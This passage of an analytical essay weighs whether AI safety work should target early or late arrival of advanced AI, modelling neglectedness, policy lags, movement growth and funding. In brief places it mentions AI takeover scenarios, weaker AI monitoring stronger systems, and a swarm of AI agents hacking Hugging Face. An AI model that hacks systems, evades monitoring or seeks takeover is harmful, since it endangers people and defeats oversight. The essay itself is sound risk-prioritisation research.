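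The size of the effect depends on the kind of work. Ord observes that money, political influence and advocates for a cause suffer less from nearsightedness, because people can direct them to whatever turns out to matter. *Timelines to what?* contrasts a master's degree with research aimed at late arrival. The degree is flexible, so if AI arrives late, it loses value mainly because more people will be working on the problem by then. The research loses value for that reason too, but also because researchers have to guess what AI development will look like. Similarly, a scenario set in 2045 is a poor guide to particular companies and techniques, but it may still help a reader decide whether to save money or build an institution.

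Present actors also have better access to the people who matter if AI comes early, as a participant in Kokotajlo's 2020 discussion pointed out. Forethought expects them to have less access to a government project than to private companies, and less still if the leading developers are in China. But access gives them leverage only if the companies act on their advice, and a company in a close race may ignore advice that would slow it down.

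### Whether the danger is concentrated in early arrivals

Delaney's "firefighting" argument is that if the overall chance of an existential catastrophe is low, much of it probably comes from worlds where AI arrives unusually early. Half of all catastrophes might then come from the earliest 20% of arrivals, which would require the average risk in those worlds to be four times the average in the rest.

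Forecasters on the website Metaculus see a smaller difference. In November 2025, forecasts for Metaculus's *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on...* (2022) put the risk at 50% if AGI arrives in 2025–2029, 28% in the 2030s, 16% in 2040–2059 and 15% in 2060–2099. If those periods have a 20%, 35%, 25% and 20% chance of containing the arrival date, the total risk is about 27%, and 37% of it comes from the earliest period, where the risk is 2.4 times the average of the others. The forecasts deserve some caution because the question doesn't close until 2125 and an existential catastrophe might leave nobody to score them.

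Forethought also thinks the risk of AI takeover is probably lower if AI arrives late. By then people will have put more resources into preventing takeover, and advances in mathematics, cybersecurity and other fields may help. AI will probably also take longer to go from automating research to greatly exceeding human abilities. This slower transition would help because many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones, which works less well when capabilities jump quickly.

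The main reason to doubt that present work counts for more if AI arrives early is that today's methods of building AI may be unusually safe. Current systems learn first from human writing and so gain a deep understanding of human values. It would be harder to instil those values in a system that had learned only by winning strategy games. AI that arrives early will probably be built with current methods, while AI that arrives late may be built with more dangerous ones.

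Even if the danger is greater when AI arrives early, effort may not achieve more then. Delaney's counterargument is "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for assuming that the cards you need to win will come. People who think catastrophe is very likely may do better to focus on scenarios where AI arrives late, because success is more plausible in them. One way to model this is with an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the effect of a little more effort is proportional to s × (1 − s), where s is the chance of success. The effect is greatest when that chance is near 50%.

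With the Metaculus risks of 50% for 2025–2029 and 28% for the 2030s, this formula gives 0.25 and about 0.20, so effort achieves only about 1.2 times as much in the early period as in the later one. For a pessimist who puts the risks at 95% and 70%, it gives about 0.05 and 0.21, so effort achieves less than a quarter as much in the early period. Believing that early arrival is more dangerous therefore favours early work if the risk estimates are moderate, but late work if they are as high as the pessimist's.

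### Switching plans later

Delaney also argues that it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the other way round. For example, a researcher might expect AI to arrive at the end of either 2028 or 2036. If she spends 2027 and 2028 preparing for early arrival and AI doesn't come, she still has eight years to prepare for 2036. If she spends those first two years preparing for late arrival and AI comes in 2028, she has no time left to prepare for early arrival.

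This argument works only for tasks that can wait. Delaney notes that community building takes years and can't be rushed later. Forethought's examples of slow work include outreach to students, supporting candidates for junior political office who may later hold higher office, and developing AI safety research in China. Someone who postpones this work until 2029 may not be able to make up the two lost years with extra effort. The option to switch therefore favours focusing on early arrival for much technical research, but gives little reason to delay work on institutions.

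A researcher who follows this argument may also never switch to preparing for a late arrival. If she thinks each year that there is a 30% chance AI will arrive within two years, she will have the same reason each time to prioritise early dates, and she may still be doing so in 2036. She can avoid this by setting aside a fixed share of her effort for late dates.

### Work that remains useful

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose arguments *Timelines to what?* draws on, expects work focused on early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, but thinks work focused on late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. One reason for the first claim, according to Forethought, is that direct work on early arrival builds a research community that can turn to other problems later.

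What matters is the difference between the two directions. Let t be how useful early-focused work is if AI arrives late, as a fraction of what late-focused work would achieve there. Let u be how useful late-focused work is if AI arrives early, measured in the same way. A unit of early-focused work is then worth v(S) + t × v(L), and a unit of late-focused work is worth v(L) + u × v(S). Early-focused work is better if

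v(S) × (1 − u) > v(L) × (1 − t)

If t is 0.5 and u is 0.2, this multiplies the case for early work by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If both are 0.5, transfer gives no reason to prefer either date, but it does mean that a wrong choice loses only half of the value.

Some early-focused work transfers poorly. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people preparing for early arrival may have to make assumptions about the kind of AI, so that they solve at least some cases in time. If those assumptions are wrong, much of the work is wasted. Early-focused plans can even do harm if AI comes late, in which case t is negative. One reply to Greenblatt was that AI companies have used the possibility of early arrival to justify advancing the technology themselves.

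### Which reasons overlap

Multiplying all of these together would count neglectedness more than once. Cotton-Barratt relates his model to a framework that the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours use to compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is the benefit of a solution, neglectedness is 1 divided by the work done so far, and tractability is how readily further work produces a solution. Nearsightedness affects tractability, so it can multiply neglectedness without overlapping with it. An advantage from transfer is also separate, because it concerns what the same work achieves at the other date.

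If risk is lower in late worlds because more people have worked on it, this difference overlaps with neglectedness. *Timelines to what?* avoids counting it twice by treating the gradual discovery of solutions as part of neglectedness. Only differences in risk that have other causes, such as the speed of AI progress after research is automated, can justify a further multiplier. Access to AI companies also partly overlaps with neglectedness, since Forethought thinks influence is easier to get while the field is less crowded.

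For work that can wait, r(L) already accounts for almost all of the option to switch. The researcher's eight years of work after 2028 are part of the total that the late problem will receive, so they raise r(L) and lower the value of her present work on that problem.

Double counting can cause a large error. Suppose a team gives early arrival a 20% chance and multiplies its leverage by 3 for neglectedness, 2 for higher risk and 2 for the option to switch. The leverage ratio is then 12, and early arrival gets 75% of the weight. If the risk is higher only because less work has been done, and the option to switch consists only of the team's own future effort, the factor of 3 already covers both. The correct ratio is then 3, and early arrival gets 43%.

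## When too little time is left for action to matter

If AI arrives before a piece of work is finished, that work has no effect, however neglected the problem was. A researcher with a new safety technique has to test it and then persuade a company to adopt it. An official with an idea for a rule has to draft it and get it through a legislature. Considering only neglectedness ignores these delays. Under the 1/r rule, a unit of work is worth most where the total amount of work is smallest. Nobody can add much to the total by tomorrow, so the rule would make tomorrow the best arrival date to work on, even though nobody can change much about what happens then.

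Cotton-Barratt could leave this response lag out of his formula because his early period lasted 20 years, but a team choosing between arrival dates of 2027 and 2031 can't ignore it.

### A model with a lag

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let T be the number of years until AI reaches the milestone. People have already done two units of work and add one more each year, so total effort by arrival is 2 + T. If all new work were usable, the leverage of one more unit would be 1/(2 + T). But this kind of work takes up to three years to have an effect, so only a fraction T/3 of it is usable if AI arrives within three years. Therefore

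leverage = (T/3) / (2 + T) if T is 3 or less

leverage = 1 / (2 + T) if T is more than 3

Leverage is 0.11 if AI arrives in one year, 0.17 in two years and 0.20 in three, then falls to 0.14 in five years and 0.08 in ten. Up to three years, a later arrival makes more of the work usable, which outweighs the growth in other people's effort. After that, further delay only makes the problem less neglected.

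Changing the lag from 3 to another value moves the peak in leverage to that value, so the arrival date with the most leverage depends on the kind of action. The table gives leverage for four lags.

| Longest lag | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 18 months | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 3 years | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
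| 5 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Suppose a team thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving in one year and an 80% chance of arriving in five. For actions with no lag, leverage weighting raises the one-year scenario's share from 20% to 37%. For actions that take up to three years, it lowers that share to 16%.

The fraction T/3 applies when the lag is equally likely to be any length up to three years. If the lag instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three years, some work takes effect almost at once and some takes a decade. Leverage at the five dates in the table is then 0.09, 0.12, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.08. The peak is still near three years, but it is much flatter, so choosing the wrong date matters less. For a single law with a known lag of three years, leverage is zero until year three, when it jumps to 0.20, because a partly completed law has no effect.

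The model also assumes that everyone else's work is usable immediately. If their new work has the same three-year lag, less usable work exists when AI arrives early, and the peak moves earlier, to about 2.4 years.

### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not use its powers to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. If AI had arrived in 2025, someone who started work on such a law in 2021 would have had almost no effect through enforcement.

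The lag was shorter for the part of the law that now matters most, the rules for generative models. The EU "scrambled to modify" the Act to cover these models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Enforceable rules took about three years from then, partly because legislators already had a bill to amend.

In the United States, three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and create emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the bill the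 strongest of three serious ones before Congress but think its biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Even if the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. The methods Lifland and colleagues used in November gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. If those forecasts are right, AI will reach that milestone before most of the Act applies. The bill is also unlikely to pass that quickly. None of the 11 bills covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by mid-September.

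A law can also need more work after it passes. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025. More than a year later, Ziosi and colleagues were still examining the choices the state had to make to implement it (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

Some measures in a bill can take effect much sooner than others. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could order a halt to a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law. The bill would also let a government body limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Either step could delay the arrival date, giving slower measures time to start. A scenario in which AI arrives in early 2028 could therefore be a useful test of the Secretary's emergency power but a poor test of the rest of the Act.

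### Faster actions

Voluntary agreements can move faster than laws. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with the White House. In early December, as Hashim and colleagues reported, the White House set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline falls about three months after signing, compared with 18 months after enactment for most of the SAFE AI Act. But a company that has just hired an auditor has no findings to act on yet, and it faces no legal penalty if it later ignores them. The accord may therefore achieve less per company than a law would.

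Managers at an AI company can take some actions within weeks, such as postponing a release, restricting which staff may use a new model or increasing the monitoring of AI agents, without waiting for a legislature. Delaney cites internal policy and governance work at AI developers as an example of work that can matter even if AI arrives very soon. He thinks that work on US government policy matters for almost any arrival date, and that work on Chinese domestic policy and middle powers' policies matters more if AI arrives later.

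Forethought likewise thinks that detailed plans for reducing risk with "shovel-ready techniques" are most valuable if AI arrives early. These are ones a company could apply now, without years of further research. But few people can make a company use them. Delaney suggests that people at frontier developers and in key government jobs should concentrate on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates, even if both groups agree on the probabilities.

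Money often takes longer to have an effect than the work of someone who already has the right job. If full automation of AI research comes by the end of 2027, Forethought expects the AI safety community to be fairly rich but unable to spend most of its resources effectively in time. A grant may have to pay for an office, a hiring round and months of training before it produces any research, and spending tens of billions of dollars would require many such projects at once. This is the main reason funders may have more leverage in scenarios with arrival dates closer to 2035.

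Some projects need five years or more. Human genetic engineering is an extreme case. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026) defends it as a way to produce more intelligent people who could reduce the risk from AI, but those people would first have to be born and grow up.

### The last chance may come before arrival

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that forecasters should predict the point of no return, which he thinks could come years before the AI milestones they usually choose. Similarly, American voters can no longer change who the next president will be after the November election, even though the president doesn't take office until January.

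Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the last chance could pass early. A company might have an unreleased superhuman system that it doesn't know how to make safe, and too little time to convince competitors of the danger before they build their own. Less capable AI systems might become so profitable that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development or keeping them out of positions of power. Or AI might become good at persuasion before it is good at much else, making public debate so tribal that companies and governments can't take the risk seriously.

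The second example applies most directly to legislation. A political movement that starts before companies and workers depend on AI will meet less opposition than one that starts afterwards, even if the most dangerous systems are still years away.

A weak law could also use up the chance to pass a strong one. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the opportunity to regulate AI seemed wide open but that this bill could "slam it shut". If he was right, the last chance for strong regulation might have been lost that autumn, whatever the arrival date. About six weeks later, he and his colleagues described three stronger bills, so the opportunity still existed. But none of the three had passed, and a weaker law could still pass instead.

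In the model, an earlier deadline shifts the leverage curve towards later arrival dates. If the deadline is one year before arrival, work with a lag of up to three years has no leverage over arrival in one year. Its leverage is 0.11 for arrival in two years, 0.17 in three and 0.20 in four. Leverage is now highest for arrival in four years, although the work takes no longer than before.

Kokotajlo adds that influence might fade over several years and may already be fading. In that case there is no single deadline, and acting sooner is worth more even when arrival is far off. If influence declines steadily to zero over the two years before arrival, a measure that takes effect halfway through has half the influence it would have had at the start.

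The last chance to act can also come after the milestone. If the milestone is the full automation of AI research, people may still be able to decide how to use the first automated researchers and whether to let them build more capable systems. The period in which people can make these decisions will probably be longer if AI arrives late. A team should therefore estimate the time left before the last chance to act, which may be shorter or longer than T.

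### Playing to your outs

Delaney's "playing to your outs" argument for favouring later dates takes its name from card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where an out is a card that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should plan around drawing an out instead of trying to limit the damage, which nearly always ends in defeat.

The forum user landfish applied the idea to AI in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and thinks humanity is very likely to fail. Landfish accepted that the chances might be very poor, but thought people would work better if they looked for ways they could still win.

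The mathematical argument uses the same S-shaped success curve as before. In Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional security expert explains why she won't try to save a badly run start-up. The odds against its product being secure are 1,000,000 to 1, and good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. Her help would make success five times as likely, but the chance would still round to 0.0%. She would rather help a project with a 15% chance of success, which extra work might raise to 30% or even 80%.

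The curve is logistic if effort multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The table shows the effect of multiplying those odds by five from various starting points.

| Chance of success before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 5 in a million | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
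| 90% | 98% | 8 |

In Kokotajlo's 2020 example, the chance of success, s, was 10% with warning shots and 1% without them. s × (1 − s) is then 0.09 with warning shots and about 0.01 without, so a little more effort raises the chance of success about nine times as much when there are warning shots.

This doesn't mean people should assume they are in a hopeful world, which deserves most of the effort only if it is likely enough. Suppose early arrival has a 60% probability and a 1% chance of success, while late arrival has a 40% probability and a 20% chance of success. Multiplying each probability by s × (1 − s), where s is the chance of success, gives early arrival only 8% of the weight. But if late arrival has a probability of just 2%, early arrival gets 75%, even though success there is still unlikely.

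Yudkowsky's fictional expert warns against ignoring how probable a scenario is. When her companion proposes assuming that the bad news is false, because winning is impossible otherwise, the expert replies that someone might perhaps do this once in a lifetime. People who do it repeatedly end up planning for a world that is very unlikely to exist. If late arrival, a binding international treaty and an easy technical solution each have an independent 30% chance, a scenario that assumes all three has only a 2.7% chance, even though it may look like the only future worth preparing for.

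Landfish also warned against betting on one clever scheme, and thought that playing to your outs might mean spending most of your time looking for them. Commenters on the post were more sceptical, because a Magic player can often work out which cards would win, but nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI transition could go well. Someone who believes only one way is left may take drastic action and ruin other ways they hadn't noticed. Another commenter expected a hundred people playing to their own outs to interfere with each other.

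Uncertainty about the outs also makes it risky to dismiss an early arrival as hopeless. In the example with a 60% probability of early arrival, suppose there is a 10% chance that success in that case is 30% likely instead of 1%. The average of s × (1 − s) for early arrival then triples, from about 0.01 to 0.03, and early arrival's share of the weight rises from 8% to 22%. A team that thinks early arrival is nearly hopeless should ask how sure it is before leaving early dates out of the set.

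This argument can overlap with the one about response lags. If success is unlikely in 2027 mainly because safety measures will not be ready, the usable fraction in the lag model already reduces leverage for that reason. Applying the success curve as well would count the shortage of time twice. The curve captures a separate effect only if success is unlikely for other reasons, such as a technical problem so hard that even work finished in time would probably fail.

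### Having plans ready

A lag consists of preparation and execution, and the preparation can be done in advance. Officials who have worked through a scenario of early arrival can draft an emergency order, decide who would sign it and agree with companies on how the companies would carry it out. If AI then advances suddenly, the officials will still need time to act, but less of it. The EU's legislators had a similar advantage in 2023, when they could add rules for generative models to a bill they had been working on for two years.

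If half of the model's three-year lag is preparation, and a good scenario prompts people to do it in advance, the lag falls to 18 months. Leverage then doubles from 0.11 to 0.22 if AI arrives in one year and rises from 0.17 to 0.25 if it arrives in two. It doesn't change if AI arrives in three years or later, because people already had enough time to act. Preparation therefore helps most with the early dates that the lag seemed to rule out, which is a reason to keep some early scenarios in the set even if most of their readers work slowly.

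This reply is weaker when preparation is a small part of the delay. A bill drafted in advance still needs a majority, and an audit planned in advance still needs trained auditors. Preparation also takes time. If a team publishes its scenarios in January and officials first use them in an exercise in September, the scenarios won't help with an arrival in June.

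## What fields and institutions gain from a later arrival

If AI arrives late, some of the work people do now has time to multiply. A year spent on recruiting may lead to many years of useful work by 2045, but to very little by 2028.

### Growth first, research later

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* considers what people should do first if most of the danger from AI is probably 25 to 35 years away. He recommends concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the first decade, and argues that most research on particular risks can wait until people see the problem more clearly.

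Suppose a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs people with more general skills. The sooner someone notices, the fewer years it wastes. People who acquire skills early can also use them for longer, and an organisation benefits for longer from early changes that make it more efficient or less likely to collapse.

Growth can have a larger effect. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. The returns from recruiting can grow faster, and Ord thought one hour of early recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of later work. A movement takes about 21 years to grow a hundredfold at 25% a year and 48 years at 10%, so his claim is plausible only for distant arrival dates.

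Ord made an exception for early research that helps a field grow. Such research can show whether a risk is credible and persuade academics to take it seriously. It also gives donors and recruits something concrete to support, since a movement that stays abstract for too long is hard to maintain.

### Cotton-Barratt's second model

Cotton-Barratt's first model assumed that present work has no effect on how much other people do later. His second goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work attracts more work in proportion. Let h be the total work people have already done on a problem, and let it grow by a fraction g each year. After T years the total is h(1 + g)^T. One extra unit now makes it (h + 1)(1 + g)^T. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, as before, the extra unit adds

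[ln((h + 1)(1 + g)^T) − ln(h(1 + g)^T)] / ln(y/x) = ln(1 + 1/h) / ln(y/x)

which is approximately 1 / [h × ln(y/x)] when h is large.

Raising a field's total work by 1% today is worth the same whether AI arrives in two years or in twenty. With a later arrival, the total is larger and each unit of work matters less, but a unit added today will have grown by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

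Multiplying by the probability of each problem and dividing one by the other gives

v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

Five researchers' estimates of the second ratio were 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. The median of 3 means that people had so far done three times as much work on late arrival as on early arrival. With the median probability ratio of 0.22, v(S)/v(L) is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late-focused work is about 1.5 times as valuable as early-focused work. Early-focused work would be more valuable if the second ratio were above about 4.5, as two of the five estimates are.

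Late arrival gets more weight at the median only because the researchers thought it much more likely. Leverage in this model is still three times as high for early arrival. An early-to-late probability ratio of 0.22 gives early arrival 18% of the weight, and multiplying that ratio by 3 raises its share to 40%. Even a model with assumptions that favour late arrival therefore gives early dates more weight than their probability alone would.

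That may no longer be true. If most safety research now concerns today's AI systems, people may have done more work on arrival in 2028 than on arrival in 2045. If they have done twice as much, h(L)/h(S) is 0.5, and early arrival's share falls from 18% to 10%.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between his two models. He also concluded that work on late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people should design it with this in mind.

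### When growth levels off or comes from outside

The second model assumes that growth never levels off. Suppose instead that a field starts with 100 researchers and grows by 25% a year until it reaches 1,000, just over ten years later, when everyone suitable has joined. One extra recruit at the start makes the field 1% larger while it is growing, but the field reaches its limit only about 16 days sooner and is no larger afterwards. The recruit adds 1% to total work if AI arrives in ten years, but only about 0.3% if it arrives in twenty.

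Another assumption is that the field's own work causes its growth. If people join mainly because new AI products alarm them, they would have joined without that work, and one extra recruit today is still one extra person in 2045. The first model then applies, which again favours early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought both assumptions were probably unrealistic and that both favoured late arrival.

The choice of a logarithm also matters. If the chance of success instead rose with the square root of total work, and work grew by 25% a year, a 1% boost would add about six times as much for an arrival in 18 years as for an arrival in two years.

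### Growing faster than everyone else

Most cases lie between the two models, because some growth comes from earlier work and some from outside. Let a be the annual growth of whatever one unit of present effort produces, such as trained researchers or invested money, and let g be the annual growth of everyone's total work. Leverage depends on the contribution's size relative to the total, so

leverage for arrival in T years = leverage now × [(1 + a) / (1 + g)]^T

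Setting a to zero gives the first model, and setting a equal to g gives the second. The table applies the formula to the 10% to 25% annual growth that Forethought cites for the effective altruism community, with current leverage set to 1.

| Years until arrival | Size after 10% annual growth | Size after 25% annual growth | Leverage if a = 10%, g = 25% | Leverage if a = 25%, g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
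| 2 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 5.96 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 5.56 | 55.5 | 0.10 | 10 |

If a group's work grows only 5.6-fold over 18 years while total work grows 55-fold, each unit the group invested at the start loses nine-tenths of its leverage. A later arrival increases the group's leverage only when its work grows faster than total work (a > g). No group can outgrow the total forever, because its own work is part of the total.

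The growth figures are rough. According to a footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of its research note, the number of people in the community grew by 10% to 20% a year between 2015 and 2020. Committed money rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021, including $16.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The footnote gives a growth rate of 24% without FTX. That is correct for five years of growth, but 2015 to 2021 is six years, which gives a rate of about 20%.

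Other people's contributions can grow much faster than a donor's savings. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of grant-makers, lists what each funder gave to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The combined total for the four largest, led by Coefficient Giving, is expected to rise from about $490 million to $1.7 billion, although the lists may count some money twice. If a donor's savings grew by 25% over that year, their size relative to the four funders' annual total would still fall by about two-thirds.

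It is unclear how much of this growth earlier safety work caused. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have long been in the field, and the *ai safety funder bulletin* finds little money so far from people won over by AI's recent prominence. That fits the second model. But much of the money still to come depends on the value of AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock market listings, mainly those of Anthropic and OpenAI, could create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. Earlier safety work did little to create this wealth, though it may influence how donors spend it.

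### Ord's long projects

In his 2026 essay, Ord gives examples of long projects that paid off. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks this has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance when Ord met him about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, in case AI arrived too soon. He finished it in time, and people have told him that it inspired them to work on the largest risks.

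These examples show that long projects can have very large effects if there is time, but not how often such projects succeed, because Ord chose them knowing how they turned out. A fair estimate of the success rate would also count the organisations that closed and the books that few people read. Giving What We Can grew from two founders to 10,000 members in 17 years, an average of about 65% a year. That is far above the rates Forethought cites, so it was probably exceptional.

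The argument might still hold if we counted the failures. If one project in ten multiplies its founders' impact by 2,000 and the other nine achieve nothing, the average multiplier is 200. If only one in 5,000 succeeds, the average is 0.4, and the founders would do better to work alone. Nobody has counted the failures, so the examples support long projects but don't show how much weight to give them.

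These examples also come from years in which AI didn't arrive. Someone who avoided long projects in 2009 because AI might arrive by 2020 would have lost out, but the decision could still have been reasonable given what people knew then. Fields can also form without their founders. Even without Dafoe, recent AI products might have led governments to hire AI governance experts, in which case his contribution was to make the field larger and better prepared when they did.

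Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation's early bets on AI safety now "look quite prescient". One of those bets was Redwood Research, a safety organisation it helped to start. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Berger says Redwood's expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropy. He is describing his own organisation's successes, so the problem of hindsight applies here too. Still, an institution that already has staff can respond to an emergency much faster than one that has to recruit them first.

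Ord's calculation about writing another book doesn't rely on hindsight, because he hasn't written it yet. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write it, publish it and find readers. He gives AI a one in five chance of arriving before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have without that risk. Writing it is still the better choice if that original value is more than 1.25 times the value of an alternative that has its effect immediately.

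If the chance of arrival within five years is 65%, the book keeps only 35% of its value, so it has to be almost three times as valuable as the alternative. Both calculations account only for whether the book comes out in time. Ord adds that direct work on AI safety may also be worth more now because it is neglected, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He still guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

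### Why money is hard to spend quickly

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who can invest money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. Its assumptions help explain why funders may have more leverage over later dates than researchers do. Cook guessed that doubling a year's research spending multiplies that year's progress by only 2^0.3, or 1.23, and that the factor for influence is 1.15. Spending ten times as much on research in one year would then achieve only about twice as much.

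Spreading the same budget over more years avoids some of this loss. If we ignore interest and any decay in the value of research, a budget divided evenly over T years produces research in proportion to T^0.7, or about 2.6 times as much over eight years as over two. If other people's work grows by 10% a year, the total rises by a factor of 1.8 in the six extra years, and the funder has about 1.5 times as much leverage over the later arrival. At 25% a year, the total rises by a factor of 3.8, and the funder has more leverage over the earlier arrival.

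This limit applies to large sums. Someone with $10,000 can often find an organisation that will use it at once.

AI could loosen the limit. Forethought points out that once AI can do a job, a funder can employ as many AI workers as they can pay for, all equally skilled, without a hiring process. It expects that people will be able to do this safely for longer if AI arrives late, which is another reason for funders to favour later dates. But if AI agents can do much of the research long before they automate all of it, funders could spend large sums quickly even if AI arrives early, and this reason would be weaker.

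Spending money can be better preparation for late arrival than leaving it invested. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, with the highest rates for early arrival. The community was then spending at most 3%, less than they recommended even for a median arrival date of 2050. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the best rate never exceeds 5% even if AI is likely to arrive early.

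Neither model settles the question. Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of them. They consider its treatment of research by outsiders its biggest weakness, especially for late arrival. The omission hardly matters if outsiders do little research, but if they do a great deal, the funder's own schedule makes little difference.

### Careers and agreements

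Delaney notes that many people in AI safety are junior and will have more influence if AI arrives late. Someone who expects to have ten times as much influence in 15 years expects it to grow by about 17% a year. By the formula above, waiting raises her leverage only if total work on the problem grows more slowly than that. Most careers also level off eventually, so she may have no more influence if AI arrives in 40 years than if it arrives in 20.

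Some projects need time because their steps have to happen in order. Before countries can enforce a treaty on AI, they might have to agree on what it covers, test ways of checking compliance, negotiate the text and ratify it. If each step takes 18 months, the process takes six years, and doubling the staff may not shorten it much. Delaney suggests that, for this reason, some international agreements may be possible only if AI arrives late.

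Ord compared this kind of work to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. He was less certain of this than of his other reasons for starting early. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how much longer difficult research might need. If a treaty needs six years, people who want it in force by 2035 have to start by 2029, even if they think the danger is far away.

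Political conditions can also improve with time. Delaney argues that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advice on AI safety may do better to plan for later dates. A change of government could raise leverage suddenly, but the next administration might be no more receptive.

### Movements that fade or drift

Influence can shrink over time as well as grow. Cook and Corlouer assumed that influence over AI developers loses half its value about every three years, as new companies overtake the ones that funders know. At their rate, influence bought today retains about 14% of its value after eight years and 1% after 18. They also expected its price to eventually reach about 50 times the 2015 level as other groups compete for it. Someone preparing for a 2045 arrival may therefore gain more by training people who can work with any developer than by cultivating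 contacts at one company.

A movement can also lose its resources suddenly. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion was the wealth of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the exchange FTX, which collapsed the following month. They estimated that the community's funds had grown by 21% a year since 2015, but without Bankman-Fried's money the rate was about 6%.

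Forethought accepts that a movement might fizzle out, lose its resources or drift from its original values, but argues that adjusting the growth rate can account for these risks. For example, 20% annual growth with a 5% chance of collapse each year averages out at 14%. At that rate, one unit of effort becomes about 11 units, on average, after 18 years. But there is a 60% chance that the movement has collapsed by then and the unit has produced nothing, so relying on this growth is risky despite the high average.

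Drift is harder to measure because a movement's membership and income can keep growing while its members lose interest in the problem it was founded to solve. Ord warned that rapid growth might change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. If a movement grows by 25% a year with a 10% annual chance of collapse, its expected size after 18 years is about 8 times its present size. With 18% growth and a 3% annual chance of collapse, it would be about 11 times, so people preparing for late arrival may do better to recruit more slowly.

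## How the value of a good outcome changes with the date

The fifth premise of the case for favouring early arrival was that a good outcome is worth about the same whenever it comes. MacAskill and Taylor think people comparing early and late arrival have neglected this assumption. In Forethought's research note, they estimate that a future without takeover is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research is fully automated in 2035 rather than 2027.

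### Two products

The paper's scale for the value of the future runs from 0, for an AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. Let V be the expected value if there is no takeover, and S the chance of avoiding one. The expected value of the future is then S × V, so people can raise it by raising either S or V.

Work against takeover raises S, so

benefit = reduction in takeover risk × V

If a research programme cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point, the benefit is 0.01 × V. That is 0.0027 if V is 0.27, but only 0.0021 if V is 0.21.

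Other work raises V, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to seize power. Here

benefit = increase in V × S

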